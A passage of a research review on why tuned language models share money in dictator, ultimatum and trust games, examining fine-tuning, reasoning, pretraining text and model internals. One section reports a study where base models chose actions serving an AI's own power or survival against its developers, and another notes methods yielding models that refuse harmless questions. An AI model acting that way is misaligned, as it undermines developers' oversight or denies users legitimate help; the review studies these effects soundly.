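| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Selfish training seemed to make the model stricter about fairness. The copy trained to be selfish refused every offer of 15 and most offers of 20 and 25, although a purely selfish responder would accept any offer above 10, since each gives it more points than a rejection. Its acceptance threshold rose to between 25 and 30 points, while GPT-4o's was close to 15.

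The training examples may explain part of this. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish second player always does better by defecting, so the correct answer for that player was 0 in all 400 examples. If 0 also stood for rejecting an offer, the model may have kept answering 0 when it moved second. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model accepted nearly every offer of 30 or more.

Lu and colleagues also fitted one utility function to all the games together. In the notation used here, $\beta$ fell from 0.61 to 0.22 after selfish training, as expected, and $\alpha$ fell from 0.04 to −0.03. A negative $\alpha$ implies that the model slightly prefers being behind to being equal. That doesn't fit a responder who refuses 25 points to get 10, so the combined estimates hide the most surprising result.

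A few hundred examples from one game can therefore change how a model plays others, sometimes in an unexpected direction. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o became so cooperative, because it started from a model that OpenAI had already tuned. When the same model put other people's safety above its own in questions about buying self-driving cars, Lu's team suggested that helpfulness and harmlessness training might be responsible, but they had no base model to test that on.

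### Why reasoning models share less

Later training can also reduce sharing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. Each model played every game 100 times.

| Answers directly | Reasons first | Dictator giving | Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% |
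| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same, with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% |

OpenAI's o1 seems to have sometimes switched to selfish play, while DeepSeek-R1 seems to have settled on a smaller gift, a difference the averages alone don't show. o1 gave nothing in 16% of games, and its average and standard deviation are what they would be if it had split the money equally in the rest. Nearly all of R1's gifts were close to its average of 28%.

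Reasoning didn't consistently change the smallest share a model would accept, which fell from 10% to 7% in the OpenAI pair and from 9% to 8% in the Gemini pair but rose from 10% to 22% in the DeepSeek pair. DeepSeek-R1 gave less as dictator and demanded more as responder, which suggests less altruism and a stronger dislike of getting less than the other player. Lu's team found more purely selfish behavior in OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which hardly ever cooperated in any role except when accepting ultimatum offers.

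Switching on extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gifts without changing the model, so reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may not have removed the generosity that preference tuning added. Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to work through a public goods game in 15 steps, and the share of games in which it contributed fell from 96% to 33% with no further training. GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest", so the prompt may have pushed it towards not contributing.

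At least part of the difference therefore comes from reasoning before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models with reasoning switched on default to maximizing expected gains when the prompt doesn't give them a goal. In survey experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, reasoning brought models' opinions closer to the mixture in their training data, so it can also weaken a leaning unrelated to money. Comparisons of preference-tuned and untuned checkpoints should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both, or test both with and without reasoning.

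### An experiment that would decide

Researchers would start with one base model and use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on demonstrations that never mention money, sharing or bargaining. Testing the model before and after SFT would show how much adopting an assistant's voice, by itself, changes how the model plays the games. Researchers would then preference-tune four copies of the SFT model. One would train on judgments of helpfulness, another on judgments of harmlessness, and a third on an equal mixture of both. The fourth, a control, would train on judgments of something irrelevant, such as whether an answer uses short paragraphs.

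All four copies should get the same number of pairs, so that the mixed copy doesn't get more training than the others, as it did in Ouyang's experiment. Both answers in every pair should come from the same model, to avoid passing on differences between two models, as OLMo 3's data did. The copies should also be about equally far from the SFT model, measured by the KL divergence on ordinary requests, because a larger change in giving might otherwise only reflect stronger training.

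Each copy would play all three games in every role, with offers from $0 upwards and with the user as adviser's client, as the other player or as neither. The dictator game with an option to take would show whether a model avoids harm without being generous. If $g$ is the average gift of a copy, then the effects are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{helpfulness} &= g_{\text{helpful}} - g_{\text{control}},\\
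\text{harmlessness} &= g_{\text{harmless}} - g_{\text{control}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the helpful copy gives $55 in the dictator game, the harmless copy $40 and the control $38, helpfulness added $17 and harmlessness only $2. If the base model gave $20, most of the remaining $18 shift came from learning to write as an assistant or from preference tuning of any kind, and the SFT checkpoint would show which. The same differences can be calculated for the acceptance threshold in the ultimatum game, and for the amount sent and the share returned in the trust game.

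The researchers would need to repeat the training itself, because they can't learn how another run would have turned out from thousands of games played by one copy. If average gifts vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two kinds of training takes roughly $16\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each. With a standard deviation of $5 and a difference of $10, that is four runs for each of the four kinds of training, or 16 in total. Detecting a difference of $5 would take 64 in total.

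The necessary tools already exist. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) trains separate reward models on helpful, harmless and mixed data. The harmless ones do worse where a proper answer is better than a refusal, but better on tests that penalize answers that only look helpful. Harmlessness data evidently teach more than refusal, which is one reason to measure their effect on games directly. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains a separate model for each preference, then combines them in adjustable amounts. Researchers could use that method to increase harmlessness gradually and see whether gifts, thresholds and returns change. The paper also reports that some methods produce models that refuse harmless questions, so researchers would need to report the share of refusals to play alongside the average gift.

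A first test could use only the reward models, which would take much less compute than training language models. Researchers could give the helpful and harmless reward models the same dictator game with different answers, from keeping everything to giving everything, and compare the scores. If the helpful model scored a gift of $50 well above a gift of $0 and the harmless model scored them equally, that would favor helpfulness as the explanation. The answers should differ only in the amount, since reward models also respond to length and tone. Low scores for selfish answers wouldn't prove that training makes a model share, but if both reward models scored every amount equally, both explanations would be less plausible.

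## How much of the behaviour was already in the pretraining text?

A model may also share because it learned to from human writing before any tuning began. It could have learned this from reports of the games, examples of people dealing fairly with each other, or descriptions of what people or AI assistants are like. Each kind of text would lead a model to play somewhat differently.

A base model can learn the results of dictator experiments from reports in its pretraining text. If it has, it should continue a prompt that looks like a record of such an experiment with human-like gifts, about a third of them $0 and a quarter exactly half the money. When the prompt looks like an exam question, the model should give the textbook answer of $0. Neither kind of knowledge leads a model to split the money equally every time.

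Pretraining text includes fiction, advice columns and forum posts in which people split bills, inheritances and the last slice of cake. A model that has learned from these examples should share whenever a situation resembles them. The tuned models in Cook's experiments fit this pattern, moving towards keeping the money when the researchers disguised the division as a currency exchange. They may have learned this from tuning instead, though. Pretraining may be the most natural explanation, but nobody appears to have tested it directly by varying the amount of everyday sharing in a model's pretraining text and then measuring how much the model gives.

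Descriptions in the pretraining text influence how a model plays its role and how it predicts its partner will act. If most text about AI assistants portrays them as fair, a model should predict fair choices when the prompt casts it as an assistant. It should also predict a larger return in the trust game if most text about people portrays them as generous. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write as an assistant, so it could bring out these associations even if none of the training examples mention money.

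### What GPT-4 knew about human dictators

To test how well GPT-4 could predict human giving, Capraro and colleagues gave it the instructions from 108 dictator-game experiments. They asked it to imagine 1,000 people from the country where each experiment took place and to estimate how many would make each choice. The table compares its estimates with what people did.

| | People | GPT-4's estimate |
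|---|---|---|
| Average gift, standard games | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Average gift with an option to take | −16.7% | +17.6% |
| Altruistic choice when the verb was "boost" | 5% | 37% |
| Altruistic choice when the verb was "steal" | 29% | 55% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that giving would peak at nothing, half and everything, that fewer dictators would give when they could also take, and that altruism would be highest when the selfish option was called "steal". But it overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 standard games, and it predicted that dictators with an option to take would give on balance, when they actually took. It also did not predict how few people would "boost" their partner.

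GPT-4 predicted fewer equal splits than people made, so its error was not a general tendency to predict equal splits. The scoring may explain part of the shortfall, because when GPT-4 gave a range, the researchers spread it evenly over steps of 10%. For example, it estimated that 250 of 1,000 Finns would give between 5 and 9 of their 16 euros, and only a quarter of those counted as giving half.

GPT-4 seems to have learned roughly how dictator game experiments turn out, but not the individual results. Its training text ended in 2021, and Capraro and colleagues checked its predictions for the 69 standard games that were online before then. If it had been recalling the published results, it should have done well on these, but it predicted an average gift of 39.9% when the actual average was 29.2%. It predicted 52.5% for one experiment from 2007 in which people gave 12%, and 17.5% for one from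 2005 in which they gave 60%.

Part of the overestimate comes from one study, Kuang and Bicchieri's 2024 experiment, which supplied 16 of the 94 standard games. In those games GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 60%, while people gave 31%. Without them, the overestimate falls from about 12 percentage points to 8. The gap was widest in seven conditions labelled "social norm", with tags such as "appropriate" and "approved", where GPT-4 predicted 72% and people gave 27%. The language about what people should do may have raised GPT-4's predictions of what they would do.

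In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) later published 106 of the instructions as a test for other models and found the same optimism in GPT-4o. Both models are tuned, so their optimism could come from the pretraining text or from RLHF, and Capraro's team mention both possibilities. Giving the same instructions to the base and tuned versions of one model would help to separate the two sources. If the base version predicted gifts of about 30% and the tuned version 42%, tuning would have added the optimism.

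These predictions also show that a model's knowledge of human behavior doesn't determine how it plays. GPT-4o predicted that some people would keep everything, but in the experiment by Wang and colleagues it gave away exactly half every time.

### Changing what a model learns about people

Researchers can use synthetic-document fine-tuning to test how descriptions in training text affect a model. They train the model further on generated articles and reports that describe a chosen state of the world. *Social Priors* applied this method to Qwen3-32B. Another model wrote about 12,000 documents for each of four imaginary worlds, including news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads. The documents were written in matched sets of four. Those in each set shared a task, setting and genre but differed in why people use AI chatbots.

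In one set, all four documents are policy briefs about researchers who use AI to review scientific literature. In the prosocial world, they do it to make findings accessible to other researchers and practitioners, for the public's benefit. In the antisocial world, they leave out contrary evidence, mislead funders and put competing groups at a disadvantage. In one control world they want to advance their own careers honestly, and in the other they only want to finish the review. The experimenters trained three copies of Qwen on each world's documents.

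The prosocial and antisocial copies then played the sender in a trust game, where they had $10 and any amount they sent was tripled. When they knew nothing about the other player's past, the prosocial copies expected a larger return than the antisocial ones, whether the partner was a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent. They also sent more to people and to AI users, with a smaller difference for AI agents. Both sets of copies sent more than the original Qwen, even though the antisocial ones scored lower on a questionnaire about trust in people. Training on any such documents may raise transfers, so comparing the two sets of copies with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original model.

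The researchers also showed the models a record of the partner's past exchanges. In some games, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other participant still received the rest. The table shows the average amounts sent.

| Partner's record | Who decides the return | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 generous exchanges | A person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
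| 10 generous exchanges | An AI-assistant user | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| 10 generous exchanges | A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| 3 exploitative exchanges | A person | $0 | $0 |
| 10 exploitative exchanges | A person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| 10 exploitative exchanges | A random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The random device separates distrust from a lack of altruism. Whatever the device doesn't return goes to another participant, so a player who had only stopped valuing other people's payoffs would have no more reason to send money to the device than to a person. The antisocial copies sent $7.2 to the device and almost nothing to a person with the same record. This difference may reflect an objection to people who choose to exploit others, or an assumption that a random device's past results don't predict its next one.

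Expectations don't explain all the transfers either. When the partner was an AI user with a generous record, both sets of copies expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. A selfish sender who believed this would send everything, but the antisocial copies sent $3.7. The researchers asked for the expected return in a separate call, so the model may not have used that estimate when it chose an amount. The prosocial copies sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges but $4.3 after ten, even though the evidence against the partner was stronger by then.

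In a dictator game with a tripled gift, the prosocial copies gave AI users more on average. The antisocial copies varied a lot between training runs, and there were only three runs, so the result is weak evidence of a change in altruism.

The main result also held in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Prosocial OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.4 and antisocial OLMo sent $1.1, while the original sent $2.3. But this time the antisocial copies expected slightly more back if they sent everything ($13.2 compared with $12.6). When the record was exploitative, antisocial OLMo sent more to the device than to the person ($3.5 compared with $1.5), as Qwen had, but prosocial OLMo sent the device $6.5. Descriptions of users therefore changed transfers in both models, but not consistently by changing the return they expected.

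Kind descriptions did not make the models better at cooperating in groups. In a simulation where five copies of the same model shared a fishery, the original Qwen preserved the fish for 12 months in all five runs. The prosocial copies did so in six of 15 runs and the antisocial copies in none. The researchers had to give every model some extra training to reduce formatting errors, and the remaining errors may have contributed to the prosocial copies' failures. When one prosocial copy joined four original models, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year. None of the 15 groups with one antisocial copy did.

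The researchers also mixed the antisocial documents with ordinary web text. When antisocial documents made up only 1% of this further training, the model endorsed the documents' description of AI users 64% of the time, up from 13% after web text alone. Its average transfer to an unfamiliar person was $4.4 at 1% and $3.5 at 100%. A small share of antisocial text was enough to change the model's statements about users, but its effect on transfers is less clear.

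*Social Priors* can't show where a tuned model's fairness originally came from, because Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct had both gone through post-training before they were trained on the new documents. Those documents could override what the models had learned before. Pretraining text comes first, so later conversations and preference judgments could override it. In a separate comparison in the paper, a pretrained OLMo checkpoint with some conversational training mostly described AI users as people completing tasks, while the final checkpoint mostly described them as people pursuing their own goals. Post-training can evidently change these expectations too.

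### Changing the text before post-training

To find out whether an effect of pretraining text survives tuning, researchers have to train models from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from text with most passages about AI removed. For the other two, they added generated documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behave badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

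They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against the developers' interests. The base models had been trained on multiple-choice questions late in pretraining, so the format was familiar. They also varied the wording and the order of the answers, which avoids many of the problems that make base models hard to test in money games. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

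| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions matched by generated documents | Questions on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The first column is a fairly easy test, because the two models with added documents had been trained on thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question. The second column uses questions for which the researchers generated no documents. Good examples still had a large effect on those questions, while bad examples had none.

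All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt that specified a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The gap between them narrowed from 36 points before post-training to 25 points afterwards, which is good evidence that tuning doesn't erase what a model has learned about its own role.

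But the model pretrained on bad examples was worse than the one pretrained on ordinary text before tuning and better afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that many bad examples early in training may make the behavior easier for post-training to correct. If sharing worked the same way, a model pretrained on more selfish text could end up more generous after tuning than one pretrained on less, and nobody could infer from the text alone how much the tuned model would give.

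These questions are about deception, power and shutdown rather than money, but the design would suit the dictator game well. Researchers could pretrain one model with added documents in which AI assistants divide money equally, and another with documents in which they keep it all, then measure both models' gifts before and after the same tuning. They should train more than one model on each kind of text, because Tice and colleagues' error bars cover different prompt formats, not repeated training runs. Each run took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

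### Looking for generosity inside a model

Another approach is to look for internal activity that controls giving and check whether it existed before tuning. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* did the first half of this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, each a direction in that activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept.

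In the dictator game, the model gave an average of 46.4% under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts and selected 2,048 features, out of more than eight million, that differed consistently across nine versions of the wording.

They then changed features directly, in one test by keeping the generous prompt but setting selected features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing 328 randomly chosen unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points. The first group therefore affects giving rather than just correlating with it.

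In a second test, the researchers combined the features into one direction and pushed the model along it under a neutral prompt. Pushing towards the generous side moved dictator gifts towards half, raised the average transfer in the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. Pushing the other way moved dictator gifts towards nothing.

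Neither motive explains that combination well. More altruism would have lowered the acceptance threshold, and more inequity aversion would not have raised transfers without a good prospect of repayment. A simpler explanation is that the direction pulls answers towards the middle. Some of the features promote words such as "split", "middle" and "50". The push hardly changed answers to three arithmetic puzzles, but those have a single correct answer. A better check would be to ask the model to divide $100 between two accounts that both belong to it.

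The test also can't show when the model acquired these features. If the dictionary came from the base model and its features still controlled giving in the tuned one, they probably existed before tuning. The paper says only that the dictionary is for the "Llama-3.1-8B model family", which could mean either version. Even if it came from the base model, researchers would have to steer the base model with the same features to find out whether they influence how it divides money.

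*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) made that kind of comparison for political opinions, using the base and tuned versions of the same Llama model. Llama 3.1's post-training included SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. Tam used tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", and measured where their activity fell along that direction.

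The base model often wrote in a partisan voice. It continued the Heritage Foundation prompt as the foundation itself might, while the tuned model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The tuned model's scores along the partisan direction also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.235 for the base model. Five features linked to particular political messages were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one.

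When Tam pushed both models along two of these five features, one Republican and one Democratic, the base model's text became more partisan but the tuned model's stayed balanced. Earlier work had shown that pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction could make it write partisan text. She concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the model's output.

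"Weakened" may be more accurate than "cut". A push along the whole direction moved the partisan score about eight times as far as an equally strong push along the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric, so the tuned model may only have needed a harder push. Tam also found the direction in the tuned model, and acknowledges that a base model's score along it may not measure partisanship. Finding similar directions separately in the two models would be stronger evidence that tuning had preserved it.

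If tuning affected sharing the way it affected politics, a tuned model that usually splits the money equally would still retain both the selfish and generous responses. The drop to 22.1% after one word in the prompt fits this. But changing Llama's features easily changed how much it gave, while its political text hardly changed. The two experiments changed different numbers of features, and the tasks also differed, since a model can answer a political prompt by listing several views, but a model playing the dictator has to name an amount.

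### Does tuning select or create?

A base model gives every possible amount some probability, and in the reward-tilting formula, preference tuning only rescales those probabilities. If any probability above zero counts as "already learned", no experiment could refute the claim that tuning selects among behaviours the base model already has.

The size of the change is more informative. Suppose a tuned model splits equally 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. If its base model did so 30% of the time, tuning multiplied the odds by 21. If the base model did so once in a thousand plays, tuning multiplied them by about 9,000. "Selecting" reasonably describes the first change but is misleading for the second. The formula allows both, and for the same penalty, the second needs a difference in reward only about three times as large.

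The claim currently has more support outside money games than inside them. Text about AI changed choices in base models, and much of the effect survived tuning. Political structure also appears to have survived tuning in Llama. In Fortier's metaphor experiment, a few examples easily strengthened a comparison that the model already favored but did much less for a rare one. For dictator giving, the evidence only shows that tuned models have learned that people often share and can give different amounts when prompted. Both findings are compatible with selection, but they could also hold for a model that learned to share only during tuning.

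It would count clearly against selection if a base model followed the rules but almost never shared under any neutral wording, while its tuned version nearly always did. Evidence that tuning had introduced a new rule for sharing would also count against it. For example, a base model might give half whatever the payoffs, while its tuned version gave $25 out of $100 when the experimenter tripled the gift. That would leave each player with $75, so the tuned version would be equalizing earnings, which the base model had never done.

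Researchers could also remove material from the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues used lists of terms to filter out text about AI, removing about 9% of the data. A similar filter could remove descriptions of the three games, or portrayals of AI assistants as fair. If a model trained without that material shared just as much after tuning as one trained with it, that material would not be the source of the sharing. Everyday examples of fair dealing would be much harder to remove, because they appear in nearly every kind of writing about people.
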